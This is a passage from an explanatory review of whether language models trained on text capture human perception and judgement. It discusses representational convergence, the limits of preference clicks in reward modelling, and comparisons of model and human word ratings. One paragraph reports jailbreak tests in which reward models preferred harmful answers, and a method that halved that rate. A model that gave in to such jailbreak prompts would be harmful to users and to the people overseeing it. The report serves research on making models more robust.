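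Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that common measures inflate similarity scores for larger models. Models with more dimensions look more alike by chance, and models with more layers have more chances to match by luck. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. After the correction, the correlation between a model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

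Koepke and colleagues doubt even that. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. In a collection of 15 million, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. The agreement score between the two kinds of model fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in the large one. Pairs of models trained on the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the comparison covered the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text held steady as the collection grew, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories.

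Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, but another result is more favourable to text. Within a single category of photograph, similarities computed from detailed captions agreed with a vision model's 77–85% as well as two vision models agreed with each other. However, a multimodal model wrote those captions after receiving the images, and few people describe photographs so thoroughly, so ordinary text probably contains less visual detail.

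In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to researchers using different standards of similarity, which they rank by how demanding they are. Full convergence would meet the most demanding standard, while overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical concern that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, because the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about.

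*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers striking recent support. Murphy and Brostow found the direction inside each model that most increases its tendency to output a given word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation from a language model's directions to those of a model that accepts images. They then took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the second model's internal representation of a dog photograph. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant. When they applied such a change to only half of an image, the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, averaged over four language models, three of them text-only.

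That second model was trained on images paired with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. The rotated directions still worked, but they had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and related categories shared two-thirds of this smaller effect. With the same method, they found no such match in vision models trained without labels. People chose the classifiers' thousand categories, so some of what these models share with language may come from human naming rather than from the images.

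Even if a vision model and a language model converged fully, both could still differ from human judgement. The theory also concerns events that a camera and a writer can both record, and Tom's hesitation over a blunt answer doesn't show in the answer or in a photograph of it.

### Models that already receive images and sound

Defenders of text can concede much of the argument about perception, since leading models now also train on images and sound. If a caption leaves out the shade of a wall, developers can supply the photograph. The remaining dispute is mainly about how people evaluate what they perceive and how labels record those evaluations.

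Xie and Alanwar report that models often answer questions about images without using the image, and questions about a voice from the transcript alone. Xie and Alanwar also gave six vision-language models text and images that disagreed. The models generally gave more weight to the more reliable source, but they adjusted only 11–82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. More sensors would not fix this, because the model already has the information.

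The case for text as a source on human evaluation is that people constantly write about what they value, in reviews, diaries and arguments. This vast record covers many reactions that nobody could measure in a laboratory. Its weakness is that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, as choice blindness experiments showed. Adding photographs to the training data does not fix this, because a photograph shows what the viewer saw, not whether they liked it. If the viewer's opinion is recorded as a click, it is still limited by how much a click can show about what someone values.

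Rapid progress in AI is good evidence that language models have become more competent. It is often cited as evidence that text is enough, but models can become more competent without becoming correspondingly more like people. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models and found that recent ones, although stronger at science questions, arithmetic and logic, were no longer becoming more similar to a vision model at the rate the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction. Similarity to a vision model is only a rough stand-in for similarity to people, so testing whether text captures human judgement requires comparing language models with people directly, on questions where people's answers vary and none is simply correct.

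## The case that the form of the label is at fault

Another reply to Donoso is that a click loses a lot of information because annotators are asked too little. Someone who has just read two answers could also say, in words or simple ratings, how strongly they prefer one, which sentence put them off, or that they don't care either way. On this view, better questions would recover much of the missing information without brain recordings.

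### What a count of votes cannot show

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit, the other 40% prefer answer B by 5 units, and everyone clicks the answer they prefer. On average, A is worth 1.4 units less than B:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The Bradley-Terry model receives only the clicks, and the scores that fit them best give A a lead of

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

A language model trained on these scores would learn to produce A, the answer with the lower average value. Hiring more raters from the same population would only confirm the 60%. If B's supporters preferred it by 1 unit instead of 5, A would be better by 0.2 units on average, but the clicks would be the same, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the clicks.

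A 60% share, like the 730 votes out of 1,000 discussed earlier, could come from mild agreement or a sharp split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous clicks show the overall balance between two answers but not why people disagree. In each of the three invented populations below, A receives 60% of the clicks, and people with no preference choose at random.

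| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers | Would pick "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A and clicks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A developer should treat random wavering, a firm split, and a lack of preference differently. Averaging can remove random wavering, but a firm split may call for different answers for different users. If most people have no preference, the developer might ask a better question or ignore the result.

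Asking the same person twice separates wavering from lasting disagreement. Count a click for A as +1 and a click for B as −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ/2

This gives τ = 0.96 in the firmly split population. A "no preference" option measures how many people have no view. In general, a developer needs both additions.

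Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data built to match their theory, with 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 of each additional kind. Real datasets often have one label per pair. Their method also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. If annotators repeat their first answer to seem consistent, uncertain preferences will look firm. Neither addition would reveal the 5 units in the first example, because someone who prefers B slightly but reliably also clicks B both times.

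### Hidden context

People's clicks often differ for reasons that the developer could have recorded but didn't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these reasons "hidden context", a term that covers anything that affects an annotator's answer but that the reward model does not receive. It includes who the annotator is, the instructions they followed, and their random errors.

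They give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. As in the 60–40 example, users' preferences differ, here because of their income. The reward model doesn't receive that information, so it learns that mentioning the grant makes an answer worse.

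Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, this ranking matches the ranking by average value. Otherwise the two can differ, even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average value in every pair. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited comparisons.

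Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences, which harms the low-income students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could also be dangerous to favor whichever group has the most extreme preferences. They note that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. Asking annotators how strong their preferences are would not remove that incentive, since they could exaggerate the strength.

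Distributional preference learning is a remedy that keeps annotators' ordinary choices between answers but changes the reward model, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The method was tested on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The model was not told which instruction applied. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% when trained on the harmlessness labels alone. This fell to 53% on the combined data, which suggests that the model lacked information that had affected the annotators' choices.

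The range of scores also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With standard training on the combined data, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of jailbreak tests. Another version of the new method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for standard training.

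Ordinary clicks therefore retain some traces of hidden context. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the method adds assumptions about how scores vary. But its range of scores still doesn't separate lasting disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. In this case, an easier solution was to record the instruction beside each label.

### The argument for graded feedback

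*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that binary labels fail even when only one person's preferences matter. Ordinal feedback, such as binary labels, shows which answer is better, while cardinal feedback also shows by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on ordinal feedback can always select the model its developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two models whose answers differ on two prompts. One model avoids a dangerous medical error, and the other writes a slightly more polished letter. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical error and the other about the letter. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one developer will get the model they consider worse.

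Whitfill and Slocum assume that a person's preferences between models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Under these conditions, a model's value can be written as the sum of the values of its answers to each prompt. Bradley-Terry training estimates those values from how often people choose each answer, but this can be a poor measure of how much the difference between answers matters. For example, nearly everyone will prefer an answer with an obvious spelling mistake removed, or with dangerous medical advice removed, so a Bradley-Terry model would score the two improvements equally.

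The theorem covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask other binary questions, such as which of the two models someone prefers, or whether they would rather fix the medical error or the letter. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018), a paper in economic theory, shows that under suitable conditions a finite number of binary choices can reveal a person's preference ordering to any desired precision, though the underlying utility function is harder to identify. So at least part of the fault lies in which pairs developers offer, not in the two-way choice.

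*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers one such change, comparing answers to different prompts. Its theory predicts more accurate labels, because these answers tend to differ more in quality and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. The theory doesn't establish that people can sensibly compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and tax advice.

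Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask how much money the annotator would pay, at most, to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments. Whitfill and Slocum then modified direct preference optimization (DPO) so that the difference between two answers' scores had to match the stated payment, and compared this version with ordinary DPO in three experiments:

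- **Choosing between two small models.** The models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also judge which whole model they preferred. Over 401 cases, training on payments favoured the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83.3% of the time. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases.
- **Simulated annotators.** An existing reward model supplied exact strengths of preference. Training on them produced answers with a 50% higher average reward than training on the direction alone.
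- **Real labels and ordinary chatbot training.** Both methods ranked the preferred answer first about as often, 51.6% for payments and 51.1% for DPO. When the researchers weighted each case by its stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on matters of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

The experiment with small models is the most convincing evidence because it checks the result against what people wanted from the whole model. It also shows that a binary question can establish which model people prefer, since the experiment used a choice between two models to judge correctness. The simulation shows only how useful preference strengths would be if people could report them perfectly.

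The results with real labels are weak. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the payment-trained model won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model 3.8%. The gap between the two methods also depended on a setting that limits how far training can move the model. At one value, the payment method ranked the preferred answer first 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At another, both scored 34%, which is worse than guessing.

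The payments were hypothetical. Only one labeler judged each training comparison, and on a small shared set the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. But they estimated that the extra question added only 6–10% to the time per comparison.

Money is also a doubtful unit for comparing how much different people care. A low-income student may be unable to pay much for information about the Pell Grant, however badly they need it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation, which helps when people use the scale differently but also removes real differences in how much they care overall. They avoid part of this problem by assuming the goal is to satisfy one person, the developer, rather than a population.

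### How often people change their answers

Better questions only help if people answer them with some consistency. The most direct recent test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people chose between two chatbot answers to a question they had asked in the past. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

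Some of the other 32% may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversed their preference. If all of them were reversals, and each label had the same independent chance of departing from a person's stable preference, that chance would be 20%. The sample is small, so the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be random.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings from 0 to 100. They compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

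Their headline figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for prompts, is 35.7%. But more than half of those cases compared prompts that differed in meaning, so a gap in the ratings may have been justified. The 281 cases with equivalent prompts are a better test. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of them and by 16–30 points in another 12.5%. For example, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0.

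Disagreement between people is different from one person contradicting themselves, though studies sometimes combine the two. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators were highly inconsistent when the order of two complex answers was reversed. But different people judged the two orders, so the result doesn't show how often anyone contradicted themselves.

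Some apparent disagreement disappears when judges can call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two human judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, then, one judge had a preference and the other called it a tie. Forcing a choice would have turned many of those ties into agreements or opposite verdicts more or less at random.

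Group averages can be very stable even when individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where advertisements should appear in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and compared the halves. The reliability was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them. This is good evidence that preference labels aren't mere noise. It doesn't solve the problem in the first example, though, because the 60% vote for A would be just as reproducible.

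Wu flipped some of the labels in a public dataset to test how inconsistent labels affect training. In a reward model with 86 million parameters, flipping about 16% of labels halved the average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. A developer might not notice a lower error rate, since flipping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also found that flipping the 30% of labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than flipping the same number on clear pairs. If people waver most over close pairs, as the three-day retest suggests, ordinary inconsistency may do more harm than random flipping would.

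### What better questions recover

The simplest addition is a rating of strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Many datasets already include one, but according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually reduce it to a binary label before training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. It used the rating as a margin m in the training loss for its reward model:

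loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here σ is the function that converts a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. A bigger margin pushes the two scores further apart. Meta's team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as they scaled up. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that strength ratings matter much in practice, though it concerns only one way of using them.

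Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger benefit from ranking comparisons by strength of preference. They measured strength by agreement among four annotators, and improved a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. But agreement is a count of votes, so it can't show when a minority has a strong preference.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected graded preferences with written justifications. A reward model that combined Bradley-Terry training with direct prediction of ratings scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. However, the researchers improved agreement among annotators by keeping only the three most similar ratings for each comparison and removing comparisons whose ratings were still far apart. In a divided population, this could discard the strong minority preferences that a graded scale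 is meant to capture.

Stated confidence is different from strength of preference. Someone can be certain that an answer with one fewer typing error is better, but only slightly better. There is little evidence for using stated confidence. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) compared people's confidence scores with the difference between two answers' scores from a reward model trained on AI feedback, and found that they were correlated. This suggests that confidence reports contain some information about the answers, but a model may be able to infer part of it without asking people.

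Written critiques can recover the reasons for a choice, which makes them useful for training generative reward models, which write an assessment before picking an answer. If training rewards only the final pick, a model choosing between two answers can be rewarded half the time for guessing, even if its assessment is nonsense. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also reward the model for writing critiques similar to human ones. They report that models trained this way do consistently better on several benchmarks than models trained on the pick alone.

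Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues train a second model to estimate this extra reward where none exist. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly uses a small set of critiques to learn which points matter in an evaluation, then applies those points to a much larger set of plain preference labels.

Feedback on particular passages shows where in an answer the problem lies. Tom, who found answer A kind but padded, could mark the padding. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which annotators mark passages they like or dislike and explain why. The model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite forms a new preference pair with the version before it. The paper reports that training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers. The two versions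 in each pair differ only slightly and for a known reason, so the model has less to infer about why one was preferred. But the method doesn't show how much the padding bothered Tom compared with everything else about the answer.

The evidence for improving models is strongest for critiques and marked passages, while stated payments address the problem of trade-offs most directly. All three take longer than a click, so the fair comparison is with the larger number of clicks that the same wages would buy. Most of the evidence also concerns competence, such as benchmark scores, rather than similarity to human judgement.

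### Whether people can answer

Defenders of implicit signals can reasonably reply that people may not know the answers to these better questions. The objection is strongest for critiques, since most participants in choice blindness experiments readily explained choices they had not made. It also applies to numerical ratings, because someone who rates the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 is unlikely to be reporting a stable value.

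Ghafouri and colleagues also cite research from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected one a higher number. This is a particular problem for graded feedback, because the choice and the rating differ even on which option is better.

Unreliable ratings can still be useful if their errors are random. In the earlier example, raters prefer either A by 1 unit or B by 5. If each reported the strength of their preference with a random error of typically 5 units, the average of 1,000 reports would usually fall within about 0.4 units of the true average, −1.4, and so would correctly favour B. Even a million clicks could not show this, because a click records only which option a rater prefers.

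Systematic errors are more serious. If B's supporters understated their preference and reported less than 1.5 units on average, while A's supporters still reported 1, the ratings would favour A. Collecting more ratings would not help, but a measure that doesn't depend on self-report, such as response time, might. However, a study that compares such a measure only with binary labels will exaggerate its value, because asking annotators how strong their preference is might have supplied the same information in a few extra seconds.

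## Whether models trained on text share human perceptual and emotional knowledge

Psychologists have long asked people how strongly they connect words with smells, movements or feelings, and researchers can ask a language model the same questions. If its answers match people's, the model has probably learned this knowledge from text, and there is less reason to collect it by other means. Many of the questions concern sensorimotor knowledge, which is knowledge of how people sense things and act on them. Others concern emotion, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is.

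The usual standard for judging a model's agreement with people is the human ceiling, which is how well one group of people predicts another on the same task. A correlation of 0.5 between a model and people is poor if two groups of people correlate at 0.95, but excellent if the groups correlate at 0.5.

### Comparing colours and sounds from written descriptions

In 2023, Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge how similar two colours, notes or flavours are. The models received only text, such as hexadecimal colour codes, and three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared them with the judgements of people who had experienced the stimuli.

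| Stimuli | Correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.90 |
| Loudness | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| Colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) | – |
| Consonants | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.46 |
| Taste | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | – |

Marjieh and colleagues could calculate the agreement among people only for pitch and consonants, where they had collected the human data themselves. These new data cannot have been in the models' training data. The score for consonants was higher than the agreement among people, although it looks mediocre on its own. For taste and timbre, there is no way to tell whether the models or the human data limited the scores.

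The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as people do. GPT-4's explanations of its pitch ratings referred to octaves and frequency ratios, which suggests that it used music theory. A person who had never heard music could do the same with a textbook. So text contains enough information to work out how similar two notes sound to people from written descriptions of them, but this experiment doesn't test whether a model would respond to the sounds themselves as people do.

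GPT-4 did less well on a second task, in which it chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. Its agreement with English speakers was 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings, while people in a separate laboratory experiment scored 0.73. Turquoise was GPT-4's most frequent answer for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people. However, GPT-4 did separate light blue from dark blue when answering in Russian, which has a different basic word for each.

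### Rating thousands of words

Models had more difficulty with the senses in a broader comparison covering 4,442 words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), added Google's PaLM and Gemini.

The human ratings come from two public collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on nine scales. Xu and colleagues used seven of these scales, including how positive, how exciting and how easy to picture each word is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. One of the six senses is interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body. The models received the same instructions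 as the people.

All four models matched people better on the Glasgow dimensions than on the Lancaster ones. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model resembled individual people as closely as they resembled one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model's resemblance was weaker.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
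| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is an easier standard than a ceiling for group averages, because one person's ratings include quirks and slips, whereas a model may give something close to the average opinion. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.49 because they share a common view and otherwise differ at random. A model that reproduced only the common view would correlate with each of them at √0.49, or 0.7. GPT-4's ratings did resemble individuals' ratings more closely than those resembled one another on how positive words are, and even on touch, vision and hand actions. A good score here means that a model knows the typical answer, but it is weak evidence of whether the model captures how people differ.

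Xu and colleagues then compared how the ratings arrange words relative to one another, for example whether pasta is closer to noodles than to roses once smell, taste and appearance all count. Representational similarity analysis correlates the distances between all pairs of words in people's ratings with the same distances in a model's ratings. For the two OpenAI models, this correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. So even in 2023, some models had a much smaller gap for the senses than others, but all of them had a large gap for movement.

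GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. To see whether this helped, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 18 dimensions correlated with vision in the human ratings. The newer models improved most on the dimensions most closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other dimensions in place of vision, and the pattern was weaker.

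This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and neither company has published the details. Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for colour. GPT-4 beat the average of the older models by 0.15 on colours, but also by 0.16 on pitch and taste, which pictures can't show. They attributed the improvement to richer text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, argue that language models can help separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. Researchers need models that differ only in the kind of data they were trained on to do this.

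### Listing what comes to mind

A questionnaire prompts people to consider a specific dimension of a concept, such as how justice feels, but people thinking about justice in everyday life get no such prompt. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) therefore gave 21 models a more open-ended task that psychologists had already given to people.

Each model had to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and did this ten times. For "art", someone might list a painting, a concert, creativity and a feeling of awe. Another model then sorted the answers into the four categories from the original human study by Harpaintner and colleagues (2018): sensorimotor content, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations.

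Models listed many more verbal associations than people and far fewer emotions and internal states. They listed about as much sensorimotor content as people overall, but often for different words. If people listed mostly sights and sounds for "adventure" and hardly any for "theory", a model that did the opposite would match their total but correlate negatively with them. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore calculated the share of answers in each of four categories for every noun, correlated the model's shares with people's across all the nouns for each category, and averaged the four correlations.

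The best model scored 0.375, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. A second experiment used 236 other abstract words, with five answers per word and different categories, and the best score was 0.36, against a ceiling of 0.91. In both experiments, the leading models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The 2018 participants listed properties of German words, while the models received English translations. The model that sorted the answers agreed with an expert 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for two human coders in the original study. But when Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014, so the automatic sorting doesn't explain the gap. The ceiling of 0.97 assumes that the same coders judge both groups, and a perfectly human-like model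 would score somewhat lower with different coders. Ten runs of one model are also a poor substitute for a panel of different people. More runs would hardly help, since Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored about 0.31 with ten runs and 0.32 with a hundred.

These problems seem too small to explain most of the gap between 0.375 and 0.97. The results on concrete words matter more for interpreting it. In the second experiment, the best model reached only 0.53 on these words, against a ceiling of at least 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues take the gap to be specific to abstract concepts because models scored higher on concrete ones, but models generally seem to select what to list differently than people do, even for things that anyone can see and touch.

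### Rating the same kinds of content

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire to find out whether they lacked the knowledge or just didn't express it unprompted. The models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including colour, taste, movement, emotion, morality and time. Ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people's at 0.76. The paper's main text gives a human ceiling of 0.89, but an appendix gives 0.78, which would leave almost no gap between the model and the ceiling.

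| Model | Free listing | All ratings | Ratings of the senses | Ratings of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.807 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.583 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 | −0.086 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |

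Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3 4B did about equally well at free listing, although one of them was far better at the ratings. Knowing how people rate words evidently does little to make a model's spontaneous answers more like people's. Models leave out emotion and other internal content when they list freely, yet all 21 models' ratings of this content, which the table omits, correlated with people's ratings at between 0.59 and 0.79.

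The ratings also update the earlier finding about the senses, showing that a fairly small text-only model can now rate colours, tastes and textures much as people do. Two text-only models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.807 and 0.729 on the senses, while the best model of any kind scored 0.889. Many of the 21 models also accept images, including those that lead on the ratings, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of training on text alone.

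Chlapanis and colleagues blame the free-listing gap on training that predicts words from other words, and doubt that more text or larger models will close it. Fine-tuning could also explain their results. Developers had fine-tuned most of these models, if not all, to act as assistants, and an assistant asked about "justice" may lean towards definitions and related terms because labelers rewarded informative answers. Several of the newest models scored lower than older or smaller ones, which is hard to explain by a lack of sensory experience, since none of the models had any. Testing the same models before and after fine-tuning would help decide between the two explanations.

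### Features inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues next looked for the unused knowledge inside the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers can often give a feature a rough meaning by looking at the words that activate it most.

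1. Another model wrote ten sentences ending in each of 426 nouns. According to human ratings, each noun was mainly sensorimotor, internal, social or abstract.
2. The researchers removed the final noun and recorded which features were active just before Gemma would have produced it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns of the same type.
3. They then asked Gemma to list properties of the 751 nouns from the questionnaire. Just before each answer began, they recorded how active each candidate was, and correlated this with the human ratings.

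For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own explicit ratings did. For example, the smaller Gemma's explicit sensory ratings were unrelated to people's, but some of its features still tracked people's ratings. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

Chlapanis and colleagues picked the best of many features using the same words on which they report its score, so the match will be partly luck. The features also responded to some words outside their supposed topic. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory.

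They also tested whether the features affect what the model writes, by holding one feature at a high value while the smaller Gemma listed properties. Social properties increased by 14.7%, internal states by 9.4% and sensorimotor properties by 5.3%. This did not close the gap with people. Raising emotional content for every noun increases the total, but people list feelings only for some nouns.

If these results hold up, the model has information about a word's emotional and sensory character when it starts to list properties, but mostly doesn't use it. The features don't show that the model feels anything, since a feature could correlate with emotion ratings because some words tend to appear in emotional sentences.

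### What free associations add

Another way to find what text lacks is to combine it with other data and see which predictions improve. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for similar words. Ten sets of vectors came from text and ten from behaviour, such as naming the words that a given word brings to mind, picking the odd one out of three pictures, or rating how strongly words relate to each sense. Six more came from EEG, fMRI, recordings of single neurons, and eye movements during reading. The researchers grouped the eye movements with the brain data.

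For each set, they fitted a linear formula to predict 292 properties of words, most of them human ratings, and tested it on words not used in the fitting. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that the formula predicts. A score of 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse. The median R² was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and −0.04 for the brain data.

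The brain-derived vectors predicted essentially nothing, but this was a hard test. Some sets covered fewer than 600 words, and many had nearly as many measurements per word as words to learn from. Participants had read or heard whole sentences, so the researchers had to isolate the response to each word using rough rules and average it over contexts. Hussain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about other kinds of brain data.

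Hussain and colleagues found that behavioural data added some information to text. They added behavioural vectors to text vectors and compared the result with adding a second set of text vectors for the same words. The best behavioural vectors came from a collection of about 3.6 million free associations to some 12,000 words.

| Property of the word | Change in R² from adding behaviour instead of more text |
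|---|---|
| Dominance (how much control it suggests) | +0.08 |
| Arousal (how exciting or calming it is) | +0.07 |
| Valence (how positive or negative it is) | +0.05 |
| Specific emotions | +0.04 |
| Relevance to goals and needs | +0.04 |
| Social and moral relevance | +0.03 |
| Familiarity | −0.04 |
| Speed and accuracy of recognising it in print | −0.06 |

The gains are modest but consistently concern how people feel about things and what they want. They fit the free-listing results well because listing properties and giving associations are similar tasks. In both, people's spontaneous answers contain more about feelings than the output of text-trained systems does.

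However, the text side of Hussain's comparison used static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. Large language models capture the emotional meaning of words much better. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of word positivity correlated with the Glasgow Norms at 0.90. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether free associations would still add emotional information to a current model.

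Free associations are also words that people wrote down in answer to a question. If they add something that ordinary text lacks, asking people different questions can supply it without a sensor. This supports the view that the problem is the form of the label more than it supports Donoso's case for brain recordings.

### Adding pictures to the training

A better way to test whether text lacks perceptual knowledge is to compare a text-only model with a closely related one that was also trained on images. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) compared three small models derived from BERT, an early language model. SimCSE was trained further on a million sentences from Wikipedia, MCSE on the same sentences plus 83,000 captioned images, and CLAP on more than 600,000 captioned sound clips.

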